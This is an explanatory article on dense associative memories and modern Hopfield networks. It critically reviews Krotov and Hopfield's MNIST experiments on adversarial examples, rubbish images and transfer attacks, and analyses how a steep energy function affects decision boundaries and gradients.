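# Are dense associative memories and modern Hopfield networks robust to adversarial examples?

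## Hopfield networks, steep energy functions and adversarial examples

A Hopfield network is a recurrent neural network that stores patterns as low points of an energy function. Given a partial or damaged pattern, it lowers the energy step by step until it settles on a stored one. The physicist John Hopfield described it in 1982. A dense associative memory, or DAM, is a Hopfield network with a steeper energy function, which lets it store many more patterns in the same number of neurons. Many writers also call it a modern Hopfield network, though the name can also refer more narrowly to a later version with continuous states and an exponential energy, whose update is the same as the attention operation in transformers.

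Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, reported that image classifiers built on a dense associative memory (DAM) resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies them. They attribute this resistance to the shape of the energy function.

### The 1982 network

The network has N neurons, each in state +1 or −1. A stored pattern, or memory, is a list of N such values. Write σ for the current state and ξ^μ for memory number μ. The overlap between the two is their dot product. It equals N when state and memory agree at every neuron, and for two unrelated random patterns it is small, typically around √N in size. The energy is minus half the sum of the squared overlaps:

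$$E=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^{\mu}\sigma_i\Big)^2$$

The energy is low when the state lines up with a memory. Recall updates one neuron at a time. The network compares the energy with that neuron at +1 and at −1, and keeps the value that gives the lower energy. No step raises the energy and there are finitely many states, so the process eventually stops. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, compare this process to a ball rolling downhill.

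A memory's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Basins can be wide. In *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) stored 18 random patterns in a network of 400 neurons and flipped 28% of the bits in one of them. The network restored the pattern completely.

The classical network can't hold many patterns. Each additional memory contributes its own squared overlap, and Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) explain in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* that these overlaps pull the state in competing directions. For random patterns, reliable recall breaks down at about 0.14N. Dehghani traces this figure to calculations by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky that came after the 1982 paper often credited with it. Krotov (2024) points out in *Dense Associative Memory in Machine Learning* that a network with one neuron for each of the 784 pixels in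 a 28-by-28 image can hold roughly a hundred pictures, while reading Japanese newspapers requires knowing a couple of thousand characters.

The network has false minima even below the limit. For example, setting each neuron by majority vote among three memories produces a state that overlaps with each of them by about N/2. Its energy is about three quarters as deep as a true memory's, which can be enough to trap the network.

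### Raising the power

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, put the blame on the square. The energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory, so several memories contribute amounts of the same order. They replaced the square with a general function of the overlap:

$$E=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}F_n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^{\mu}\sigma_i\Big),\qquad F_n(x)=\big(\max(0,x)\big)^n$$

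The number n is the interaction order. With a plain square, n = 2 would give the 1982 energy up to a constant factor, but the version above also ignores negative overlaps. Physicists had studied powers above two since the 1980s, and the 2016 paper's main new contribution was to make models that use them trainable.

A small calculation shows what n does. Suppose the current state has overlaps of 10, 8 and 6 with three memories. Their shares of the total energy are then:

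| n | Overlap 10 | Overlap 8 | Overlap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 1.1% | under 0.01% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

The closest memory supplies only half of the energy at n = 2, but nearly all of it at n = 20. The majority-vote state has three overlaps of N/2, which together give it 75% of a true memory's energy at n = 2 and about three millionths of it at n = 20. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the minima of the resulting landscape as deeper and easier to tell apart.

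But dominance depends on the ratio between the overlaps as well as on n. If the second memory had an overlap of 9.9 instead of 8, it would still contribute 74% as much as the first at n = 30. Raising n narrows the zone between any two memories where both matter, but does not remove it.

The gain in capacity follows from comparing signal with noise. If the network is exactly at one memory, flipping a single neuron lowers that memory's overlap from N to N − 2, which raises the energy by about 2nN^(n−1). The other K − 1 memories add random noise whose spread grows like √K · N^((n−1)/2). The memory stays stable as long as the energy increase exceeds this spread, which holds until K reaches some constant times N^(n−1). The limit is therefore proportional to N at n = 2 and to N² at n = 3. Krotov and Hopfield checked this with 2,000 random memories in a network of 100 neurons, started from 10,000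 random states. The networks with n = 2 and n = 3 could not recover the memories, as the theory predicts. At n = 4 most runs ended in perfect recovery, and from n = 5 upward every run ended at one of the memories.

### From memory to classifier

To classify images, Krotov and Hopfield treat the label as the missing part of a memory. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and joined the 784 pixels of each image to ten class units, one per digit. Each memory accordingly has 784 pixel weights and ten class weights. The network holds the pixels fixed, starts all ten class units in the "off" state of −1, and updates each of them once:

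$$Y_\alpha=\tanh\Big[\beta\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\Big(F_n\big(\sum_i\xi_i^\mu v_i+\xi_\alpha^\mu-\sum_{\gamma\ne\alpha}\xi_\gamma^\mu\big)-F_n\big(\sum_i\xi_i^\mu v_i-\xi_\alpha^\mu-\sum_{\gamma\ne\alpha}\xi_\gamma^\mu\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here v_i is the brightness of pixel i on a scale from −1 to +1, and ξ_i^μ is the weight that memory μ gives to that pixel. Y_α is the score for class α, ξ_α^μ is the memory's weight for that class, and γ runs over the other nine classes. K is the number of memories, 2,000 in these experiments. The first F_n term is the memory's contribution with class α on, and the second is its contribution with class α off. The other classes are off in both. Summed over all memories, the difference is the energy with class α off minus the energy with it on, so a positive value means that switching the class on would lower the energy. The tanh function maps the result into the range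 from −1 to +1, and β sets how abruptly. The predicted digit is the one with the largest Y_α.

This classifier learns its memories by backpropagation, starting from random numbers and adjusting them until the classification error is low, so the memories are not stored images. It also updates only once, whereas a Hopfield network keeps updating until it settles. Krotov and Hopfield argue that when n and β are both very large, one update usually reaches the nearest minimum, so the two procedures agree. Away from that limit, the picture of an image rolling into a basin describes the classifier only loosely.

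When n = 2, each memory acts as a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the standard building block of deep networks in the 2010s. Let a be the part of the overlap that both F_n terms share. When a is well above zero, the difference between the terms is (a + ξ_α)² − (a − ξ_α)² = 4aξ_α. When a is well below zero, both terms are zero. Each memory therefore contributes nothing for negative a and an amount proportional to a for positive a, multiplied by its weight for the class.

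Krotov and Hopfield derive the general version by starting the class units at a small negative value instead of −1. The classifier then approximates a feedforward network with one hidden layer, whose activation function is the derivative of F_n and so has power n − 1. The approximation requires the pixels to outweigh the labels in the overlap, which is a mild assumption because there are 784 pixels and only ten labels.

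Because of this equivalence, a comparison between n = 2 and n = 30 can be treated as a comparison between ordinary networks and DAMs. The ordinary network here is small, with a single fully connected layer of 2,000 hidden units and no convolutional layers. Dehghani warns against inferring from the equivalence that any network would gain from a high-power activation function, since robustness in a DAM would not automatically make other networks with steep activations robust.

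### From features to prototypes

Networks trained at different values of n learn visibly different memories. At n = 2 or 3, a memory plotted as an image looks like a pattern of strokes and blotches rather than a digit. The pattern might help to recognise several digits, and most memories have strong positive class weights for three to five digits. This is the feature regime, in which many memories each supply part of the evidence. At n = 30, most memories look like whole digits or large portions of one, and more than 40% of them support a single class. These memories are prototypes, composites formed during training rather than copies of particular training images.

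As n increases, each decision also tends to depend heavily on fewer memories. For each test image, Krotov and Hopfield found the memory with the largest contribution and counted how many others contributed at least 90% as much. There were often many at small n, but at n = 30 there were none for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images.

In the 2017 experiments, the error on unaltered test images was 1.51% at n = 2 and 1.80% at n = 30, so the two regimes are almost equally accurate on clean data even though they classify it in quite different ways. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) reports prototypes in classical networks under a different learning rule, where Krotov and Hopfield had seen only features, so the exponent alone doesn't determine which of the two a network learns.

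### Adversarial examples and the tools for finding them

The capacity calculation and the recall simulations concern random patterns and random damage, so they don't show whether a network that repairs damaged patterns can also resist an attacker, who chooses the damage. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how much more effective chosen changes can be than random ones. For example, a unit might compute a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with all weights of equal size, while an attacker changes every pixel by a small amount ε. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, and their typical effect on the sum is 28 times that of changing one pixel (28 is the square root of 784). If each change matches the sign of its weight, the effect is 784 times the single-pixel effect. On MNIST, a one-step attack based on this principle raised a simple linear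 classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, and that strongly nonlinear models, such as those whose units respond only near a stored centre, resist them better. Krotov and Hopfield describe their own explanation as following the same line of thought.

Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Altering all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while altering one pixel by 1 gives a size of 1 under both. Comparisons between papers must also account for the pixel range, because most attack papers use 0 to 1 while Krotov and Hopfield used −1 to +1, which doubles the measured size of the same change.

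Rubbish images are a separate failure from adversarial examples because they don't have to stay close to an original image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated pictures that are meaningless to people but that networks assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence.

A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients. The gradient gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the model's error fastest. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters images to fool one model and then uses them against another. This often works because models with different designs and training data tend to misclassify the same altered images.

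The most common white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes repeated small steps along the gradient, or along its sign, and after each step moves the image back within the permitted distance of the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it as the stronger, multi-step form of the one-step attack. PGD can fail against a model that is easy to fool, so Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). AutoAttack combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with another white-box attack and with Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and not its gradients. They tested more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them the accuracy under attack was more than 10% below the published figure. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum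 test for any new defence.

Results like these leave two possible explanations for any robustness that appears at high n. A steep energy function may move the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, away from the data, so that an attacker has to make a change large enough for people to notice. Or the boundary may stay where it was while the gradient near the data becomes too flat to follow, which is one form of gradient masking. Misclassified images would then still lie close to the data, and an attack that doesn't depend on that gradient could find them. A network might show both effects to some degree.

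## The 2017 experiments: rubbish images, boundary images and failed transfer

Krotov and Hopfield begin with two conditions that a real cure for adversarial examples would meet. A classifier's training objective should be low only for images that people recognise as members of the class, and its label should change only after a substantial alteration that people can also recognise. The second condition in effect requires the decision boundary to lie far from the data. To test whether networks come closer to meeting these conditions as n rises, they descended from random noise toward each class, moved test images onto the decision boundary, and swapped the resulting images between networks.

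### Four networks with nearly the same accuracy

The four networks use the MNIST classifier design described earlier, with n set to 2, 3, 20 or 30. They receive the pixels as a list, with no information about which ones are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect training. Krotov and Hopfield chose this fully connected design because they expected adversarial problems to be worse in it than in convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch.

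The networks' error on clean test images stays between 1.4% and 1.8%. The best ordinary network trained on this task by backpropagation alone had reached 1.6%. Because these error rates are so close, a large difference under attack can't come from one network being worse at classifying digits.

Training lowers an objective that compares the class scores with their targets, which are +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine. To attack a trained network, Krotov and Hopfield freeze its weights and lower the same kind of objective by changing the pixels:

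$$C^{\alpha}=\sum_{\gamma=1}^{10}\big(Y_\gamma-t^{(\alpha)}_\gamma\big)^{2m},\qquad v_i\;\to\;v_i-\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial C^{\alpha}/\partial v_i}{\lVert\partial C^{\alpha}/\partial v\rVert}$$

C^α is zero when the network gives class α a score of +1 and every other class a score of −1. The number m sets the shape of the penalty (m = 1 gives the ordinary squared error), and ε is the length of a step. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step equally long, so the attack keeps moving even where the network's response is nearly flat, as long as the computer can still calculate the gradient's direction. With steps proportional to the gradient, the attack could stall there.

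### Descending from noise

Krotov and Hopfield looked for rubbish images by generating faint Gaussian noise and making ten copies of it, one per digit. They then updated each copy along the gradient of its own class objective until it stopped changing.

At n = 2 and n = 3 the results are speckle. The networks classify them as particular digits, but a reader could not tell which digits without the printed labels. The speckle thins out as n increases, and at n = 20 and n = 30 the descents end in legible handwritten digits, even though the networks were trained only to assign labels, not to produce images.

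The update rule explains much of the contrast. Pixels enter it only through their overlaps with the memories, so the gradient is always a weighted sum of the memories as images. At n = 2, the weight of a memory with a clearly positive overlap depends on its class weights, not on the size of the overlap, and the sum mixes many stroke patterns into speckle. At n = 30, the weight grows roughly with the 28th power of the overlap, so a memory whose overlap is 20% below the largest has about 1/500 of the influence of the memory with the largest overlap. The descent then adds one or a few prototypes, which look like digits, to the noise.

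The legible digits are good evidence that the high-n networks have learned prototypes, but weaker evidence for the abstract's claim that the minima are free of rubbish images. Gradient descent from faint noise finds only minima that lie downhill from its starting point. A search that started elsewhere or did not follow the gradient might find others.

### Walking to the decision boundary

To make the boundary images, Krotov and Hopfield took a clean test image and ranked the network's ten class scores. They then changed the pixels to lower the objective for the second-ranked class and tracked the objective for the top-ranked class, which rose. Where the two objectives cross, the two classes have the same score, so the image is on the decision boundary.

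The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs a carefully chosen step size and only gets near the boundary. The crossing method is slower but locates the boundary to within one small step. Krotov and Hopfield targeted the second-ranked class for convenience and report that, to their knowledge, other target classes give qualitatively similar results.

Krotov and Hopfield print three examples for each network, showing the clean image, the boundary image and the image at the end of the descent. At n = 2 and n = 3, the boundary image is the original digit with a little speckle that doesn't resemble the second digit. At n = 30, it looks either like two digits morphed into one or like the original digit with a faint "ghost" of the other. They conclude that a person would also find these images ambiguous, and that the network has learned meaningful paths between classes as well as meaningful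 minima.

The pictures suggest that the boundary is farther away at n = 30, but they can't prove it. People notice a ghost digit more easily than speckle of the same size. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 produces an L2 change of 2.8, and so does changing 80 pixels along the strokes of a ghost digit by 0.31. Because the gradient is a sum of prototypes, we would also expect a ghost digit whatever the distance. The descent may not take the shortest route to the boundary either, so the crossing point gives only an upper limit on the distance.

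### Attacks that transfer down but not up

Krotov and Hopfield next altered all 10,000 test images once for each network, stopping one step past that network's boundary. They then ran every network on every set. The error rates were:

| Images | Tested on n = 2 | Tested on n = 3 | Tested on n = 20 | Tested on n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.51% | 1.44% | 1.61% | 1.80% |
| Attack on n = 2 | 98.9% | 50.7% | 9.07% | 3.44% |
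| Attack on n = 3 | 33.9% | 99% | 8.71% | 3.32% |
| Attack on n = 20 | 45.3% | 63.7% | 98.9% | 5.77% |
| Attack on n = 30 | 37.6% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 98.8% |

Each network misclassifies about 99% of the images built against it, because the procedure changes each image until the label flips. In the remaining 1% or so, the network had misclassified the original image and its second choice was correct, so the attack corrected the mistake. A white-box attack therefore succeeded against the n = 30 network as reliably as against the n = 2 network, which means "robust" can't be taken to mean that an attacker with the weights will fail. The 99% doesn't show that the networks are equally fragile, however, because the attack had no limit on how much it could change an image.

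Krotov and Hopfield stress that images built against the n = 2 and n = 3 networks hardly affect the n = 30 network, which still classifies about 97% of them correctly (upper right of the table). Its error rate nearly doubles from the clean rate, but that is only about 160 more mistakes in 10,000 images.

Attacks on the n = 30 network do transfer to the others, causing errors of 37.6% at n = 2, 48.3% at n = 3 and 56.9% at n = 20. Krotov and Hopfield don't regard this as a weakness of any of the networks, because an image from the n = 30 boundary contains parts of two digits, and they think any classifier or person should misclassify a substantial fraction of such images. In their view, a good classifier should still recognize an image from the n = 2 boundary, which contains one digit and some speckle that can be ignored.

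That account fits the corners of the table better than the middle. The n = 20 network is also in the prototype regime, and its descents from noise also end in legible digits. If its boundary images were real blends of two digits, a network that matched human perception should often misclassify them. But the n = 30 network misclassifies only 5.77% of them, while the n = 3 network misclassifies 63.7%.

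A simpler explanation is that the n = 30 boundary lies farther out along all the directions tested, so an image that has just crossed another network's boundary usually stays on the correct side of this one. That would be real robustness, at least to changes of this kind. But in that case the images from n = 30 would have moved farthest and should transfer best to networks with lower n, yet they transfer less well than the images from n = 20. The n = 3 results are also odd, because that network has the lowest clean error but the attacks on n = 20 and n = 30 both fool it more often than they fool the n = 2 network. There is only one trained network at each n, so some of these differences may come from the random starting weights.

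The size of the changes also complicates the result. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences, conclude from the transfer literature that altered images transfer most reliably when they lie well beyond the boundary. Images that stop one step past the n = 2 boundary are close to the weakest transfer attack one could build from that network. A fairer test would enlarge the change made at n = 2 to the size of the one made at n = 30, then try both on the n = 30 network. The low error of 3.44% applies only to the smaller change.

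*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a later survey by the same lead author, describes a finding by Demontis and colleagues that transfer also depends on the target model's input gradients, and that models with small ones tend to resist it better. Low transfer into a high-n network could therefore be due to a flat response near the data or to a distant boundary.

### Confidence on rubbish images

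The transfer test for rubbish images measures confidence instead of error, since a meaningless image has no correct label. For each network Krotov and Hopfield produced 1,000 images by descent from noise, 100 per digit. They turned the ten class scores into probabilities with a softmax function and took the largest as the confidence:

$$P_\alpha=\frac{\exp(\beta_{sm}Y_\alpha)}{\sum_\gamma\exp(\beta_{sm}Y_\gamma)}$$

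The slope β_sm is a free parameter and was chosen so that confidence roughly matches accuracy. At a slope of 3.2, a network that gave the chosen class a score of exactly +1 and the rest −1 would have a confidence of 98.5%, which matches an error rate of about 1.5%. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, when all the scores are equal. When clean test images are grouped by confidence, the error rate falls as confidence rises, so the measure is informative about accuracy.

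| Rubbish images from | Confidence at n = 2 | Confidence at n = 3 | Confidence at n = 20 | Confidence at n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 10% | 10% |
| n = 3 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 10% | 10% |
| n = 20 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 25.2% |
| n = 30 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

Of the 2017 results, this one separates the low-n networks from the high-n networks most clearly. The two low-n networks have nearly maximal confidence in each other's speckle images, while the two high-n networks have the minimum confidence in them. Krotov and Hopfield compare this low confidence to the reaction of a person, who would see at once that the images are meaningless.

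The images from the n = 20 network are an exception to that comparison, because they are legible digits that a person could easily label, but the n = 30 network's mean confidence in them is 25.2%. The n = 30 network seems to be confident about images close to its own prototypes and unconfident about most others, whether or not they are meaningful.

The arithmetic of a high power leads to the same conclusion. An overlap a third of the usual size, raised to the 30th power, is about 200 trillion times smaller than usual, so all ten scores are practically zero for an input that resembles no prototype. Krotov and Hopfield state that their conclusions hold for any slope between 2 and 10 million. If the 10% figures still hold at a slope of 10 million, the ten scores must differ by less than about one ten-millionth. A response this flat is useful for rejecting rubbish images, but it could also leave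 an ordinary gradient attack without a usable gradient.

The slopes fitted to the individual networks are 4.7, 4.6, 4 and 26, in order of increasing n. The n = 30 network needs a much steeper softmax than the others for its average confidence on clean digits to match its accuracy, so its scores on some of those digits also fall well short of ±1. Krotov and Hopfield used the single slope of 3.2 for the table and say that the separate slopes give qualitatively similar results.

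### A high-n network as a detector

Based on these results, Krotov and Hopfield propose running a high-n network alongside a classifier that is more accurate but easier to fool. If the high-n network has low confidence in an input, the system discards the input as junk. If its confidence is high and the two networks disagree, the system uses the more accurate classifier's label. The slightly higher clean error at n = 30 then matters little, because that network rarely decides the label.

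The rule would stop the speckle images from low-n networks, but it is much less suited to adversarial examples. If an attacker alters a 3 so that the accurate classifier labels it an 8, the n = 30 network will probably still label it a 3, as it did with the correct digit for about 97% of the images built against low-n networks. If the n = 30 network is confident, the system then uses the accurate classifier's wrong answer. Krotov and Hopfield report the n = 30 network's error on adversarial images but not its confidence, so it is unclear how many of them the system would discard.

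A stricter rule would discard every input on which the networks disagree. With the n = 2 and n = 30 networks, this would discard at most about 3.3% of clean MNIST images, because two networks can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also attack it directly. Krotov and Hopfield accept this, but reply that it poses no security problem because people would interpret the resulting images as the network does. The whole defence then depends on the claim that n = 30 boundary images look ambiguous to people. Even if they do, an attacker may only need an image that looks ambiguous to a person and gets the label he wants from the system. Later researchers also tried to screen inputs with Hopfield networks, using the energy as the signal.

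### Why steep activations alone fall short

A DAM classifier is nearly equivalent to an ordinary network with a steep activation function. If that function alone made DAMs robust, engineers could use it to make any network robust. Krotov and Hopfield tested ordinary networks with high-power activations and found that they did better against adversarial inputs than ReLU networks, but worse than DAMs with the full update rule. They give no figures for the comparison and say that it needs comprehensive investigation.

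They don't identify the cause beyond saying that other aspects of the training procedure matter. One possible cause, visible in the update rule, is that the class units start at −1 in the experiments, not near zero as the equivalence assumes. The memory's class weights therefore shift the overlap before the network raises it to the power n.

A memory with an assumed pixel overlap of 200 that supports one digit (class weight +1) and opposes the other nine (−1) has a total of 210 with its own class switched on and 208 with it off. A memory with the same overlap that supports three digits and opposes seven has totals of 206 and 204 for each digit it supports. Each memory's vote is the difference between its two totals after both are raised to the power n. The specialised memory's vote is 2% stronger at n = 2 and 75% stronger at n = 30. The DAM rule therefore gives more weight to memories that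 support a single digit, which a network with only a steep activation function does not do. Whether this extra weight accounts for the gap in robustness is an open question.

A higher n is not always better. In the journal version, published in *Neural Computation* in 2018, Krotov and Hopfield describe classification as an "undemocratic" vote in which prototypes count for more as n grows. In the limit of infinite n, only the closest memory affects the result, and the DAM becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. They liken it to a radial basis function network, which has stored centres and which Goodfellow and colleagues found more resistant, but which generalises poorly. Krotov and Hopfield see their contribution as finding a range of n in which the DAM still generalises well and the adversarial problem is already much reduced.

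They also suggest training high-n networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which they expect to improve both robustness and accuracy on clean images. Another suggestion is to combine the method with convolutional layers.

### What the experiments did not measure

The preprint does not report the L2 or L-infinity size of the change made to any image, which rules out an error rate at a fixed perturbation size, such as the share of test images that an attacker can get misclassified by changing each pixel by at most 0.1. It also does not estimate the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, which is needed to tell whether the boundary has moved or the gradient has gone flat. For every n, the experiments did pair each of the 10,000 clean test images with a counterpart just past the boundary. The average distance between the paired images would have given an upper limit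 on the average margin, and comparing this limit across n would have shown whether it grows.

The comparison with human vision is based on how the printed samples look, as no volunteers judged the images. A simple test would have been to show people the boundary images from each network and count how often they named the original digit, the target digit or neither. The preprint's abstract concludes that high-n DAMs are closer to human visual perception than ReLU networks. The journal abstract instead concludes, more modestly, that they are more robust to adversarial and rubbish inputs, though the comparison with human vision remains in the body of the article.

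The transfer tables also don't test transfer between two networks with the same n. They include one network per value of n, so they only show transfer between networks with different n. An attacker could instead train a second n = 30 network from new random weights and use it to build images to attack the original. This is a realistic threat to the proposed detector because the training method and dataset are both public.

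All the published results are for MNIST, where the digits are centred, the background is uniform and 2,000 prototypes can cover most ways of writing ten symbols. The journal version acknowledges this restriction. In an undated talk, *Dense Associative Memories and Deep Learning*, Krotov also tested DAMs with n = 2 and n = 8 on features from VGG16, a convolutional network for photographs. Each model misclassified all of the images built against itself. The n = 8 model misclassified 32% of the images built against the n = 2 model, and the n = 2 model misclassified 57% of those built against the n = 8 model.

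The asymmetry has the same direction as on MNIST but is much weaker. The 32% is hard to interpret without the clean error on the same photographs. The slides give an accuracy of 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so if the transfer test used an unfiltered sample from it, most of the 32% could be ordinary mistakes. In the announcement of the talk, Krotov mentions only the idea's potential to mitigate adversarial images.

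### How other researchers received the claim

Serban and colleagues give two different verdicts in the same survey. They first object that claims that DAMs are closer to human perception, and therefore more robust, "are not empirically supported". Later, under the heading of nonlinearity, they credit Krotov and Hopfield with observing that higher-power activations increase robustness. They add that the increase isn't enough to remove adversarial examples completely and that training is slower.

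The objection is fair about human perception, which nobody had measured, and about the inference that a model resembling human vision will resist attacks. It is too harsh if it means that there were no experiments. Serban and colleagues also complain that most defence papers of the period exaggerated how well their defences worked, because they used simple datasets such as MNIST, small models or single-step attacks. The 2017 experiments used an iterative attack, but the rest of the complaint applies to them. The 2020 survey omits the remark about missing empirical support but keeps the judgement that the gain doesn't eliminate the problem.

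In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski give a more exact summary. They describe high-n networks as resistant to images transferred from low-n networks, but point out that examples generated on a high-n network still fool that network. They recommend further work on how resistance depends on n, taking prototype formation into account.

*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) cites the result without that qualification. It treats the networks as vulnerable in the feature regime and robust in the prototype regime, and reports Krotov and Hopfield as observing that attacks in the prototype regime fail because they retrieve meaningful stored examples. In the 2017 experiments, however, the attack on the n = 30 network changed the label nearly every time. Krotov and Hopfield observed that a second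 digit was visible in the images these successful attacks produced. The memories behind these ghost digits were prototypes learned in training, not stored examples.

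## What a steep energy does to the decision boundary and to the gradient

A distant decision boundary and a flat gradient can both make a network look robust. The 2017 experiments don't separate them, but we can work out how n affects each from the update rule. Raising n doesn't move the boundary in the simplest network. In larger networks it can, by changing how the memories' contributions add up and which memories the network learns. It affects the gradient more directly.

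### One memory per class

In a network with one fixed memory for each digit, a digit's score is the image's overlap with that digit's memory, raised to the power n. If an image has positive overlaps a and b with the memories for digits A and B, then aⁿ > bⁿ exactly when a > b, because powers preserve the order of positive numbers. The boundary between the two digits is therefore the set of images with a = b, for any n.

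Suppose the overlaps, divided by the number of pixels, are 0.6 and 0.5. The vote for A is 1.44 times the vote for B at n = 2 and about 237 times at n = 30. The network with n = 30 is far more confident, but both choose A.

The distance to the boundary is also the same for every n. Suppose the two memories have entries of +1 and −1 and differ at 196 of the 784 pixels. An attacker who shifts each of those 196 pixels by 0.2 toward B's value brings both overlaps to 0.55, which is on the boundary. This change has an L2 size of 2.8, and no smaller change reaches the boundary.

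The class units in the full update rule don't change this result. If each memory has a weight of +1 for its own digit and −1 for the other nine, the total for A minus the total for B is G(a) − G(b), where G(x) = Fₙ(x + 10) − Fₙ(x + 6). The overlaps here are in raw units. G increases with x, so A still wins exactly when a > b.

The same adversarial images would therefore fool both a network with n = 2 and a network with n = 30 if the two had the same ten memories. The failed transfer in 2017 must come from something this small network lacks.

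### Many memories per class

When each class has several memories, their votes add up, and n can change which class wins. Suppose one memory for A has an overlap of 0.6, and three memories for B have overlaps of 0.5 each. At n = 2 the totals are 0.36 for A and 0.75 for B, so B wins. At n = 30 A wins, with a total 79 times as large as B's. The decision switches from B to A between n = 6 and n = 7.

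Comparing two sums of nth powers gives the same winner as comparing their nth roots, and these roots approach the largest overlap in each class:

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i^{\,n}\Big)^{1/n}\;\longrightarrow\;\max_i a_i\qquad (n\to\infty)$$

With 200 memories per class, the root is at most 200^(1/n) times the largest overlap. At n = 2 that factor is 14, so many mediocre matches can together outweigh one good match. At n = 30 it is 1.19. If each memory supports a single digit, the best-matching memory determines the label whenever its overlap is more than 19% above the best overlap in any other class.

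Raising n moves the boundary, but not necessarily away from the data. In the example with one memory against three, the boundary shifts from a = 1.73b when n = 2 to a = 1.04b when n = 30, which leaves more room for images of A and less for images of B. The typical margin grows only if the new boundary runs through emptier space between the classes, which depends on where the memories and the images are.

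Prototype rules can have wide margins. A nearest-prototype classifier gives an image the label of the closest stored example. If an attacker moves the image by some distance, its distance to each prototype changes by at most that much. The label is safe until the change reaches half the difference between the image's original distances to the nearest correct prototype and the nearest wrong one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) credits Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann with showing that a margin of this kind is a tight lower bound on the size of a successful attack. The bound is guaranteed rather than estimated from failed attacks.

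Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, went further and calculated the exact smallest adversarial change. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Voráček and Hein's classifier has the best guaranteed accuracy on MNIST among deterministic methods for L2 changes, about six points above an earlier prototype method at a size of 1.58. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they measured changes with a perceptual distance and guaranteed 40.5% accuracy under attack, while an adversarially trained network had 9.8% accuracy in actual attacks.

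These results make a real gain at high n plausible, but they may not apply to DAMs. Voráček and Hein designed their classifier for guaranteed robustness, while a DAM learns its memories by reducing classification error. In addition, the memory with the largest overlap is sure to be the nearest only if all memories have the same length. Many memories learned at high n have near-zero values around the strokes, where handwriting thickness varies, so their lengths probably differ.

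### What else changed with n in training

Changing n can also affect the boundary through training, because networks learn stroke patterns at n = 2 and prototypes at n = 30. But these networks differed in both n and the exponent m, which shapes the error penalty. In their 2016 paper, Krotov and Hopfield set m to between 2 and 4 at small n and to about 30 at n = 20 and n = 30.

Krotov and Hopfield explain that a large m makes training concentrate on mistakes and push the boundary away from examples that are only just correct, which directly widens the margin. If the 2017 networks used the same settings, a wider margin at n = 30 could be due partly or wholly to m. Isolating the effect of n would require training networks with different n and the same m.

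*Improved Robustness and Hyperparameter Selection in the Dense Associative Memory* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) gives some reason to think this is feasible. After rescaling the overlaps, McAlister et al. trained networks to recall random patterns with n as high as 100, keeping m at 1 throughout. "Robustness" in the title refers to numerical stability and tolerance to training settings, not resistance to attack.

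### Where the gradient disappears

A white-box attacker lowers the objective C^α by changing the pixels. Differentiating it through the tanh and the energy function gives:

$$\frac{\partial C^{\alpha}}{\partial v_i}=2m\beta n\sum_{\gamma=1}^{10}\big(Y_\gamma-t_\gamma^{(\alpha)}\big)^{2m-1}\big(1-Y_\gamma^2\big)\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi_i^{\mu}\Big[F_{n-1}(u^{\mu}_{\gamma,\mathrm{on}})-F_{n-1}(u^{\mu}_{\gamma,\mathrm{off}})\Big]$$

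Here u is the memory's overlap including the class weights, computed with class γ switched on or off. Krotov and Hopfield train the memories using a derivative with the same factors. Because the factors multiply, a class contributes nothing to the gradient if any factor is zero.

The factor 1 − Y² is the slope of the tanh. At an argument of 9, the true slope is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, Y rounds to exactly 1 from about that point on, so the computed slope is exactly zero. In 64-bit arithmetic the same happens from about 19.

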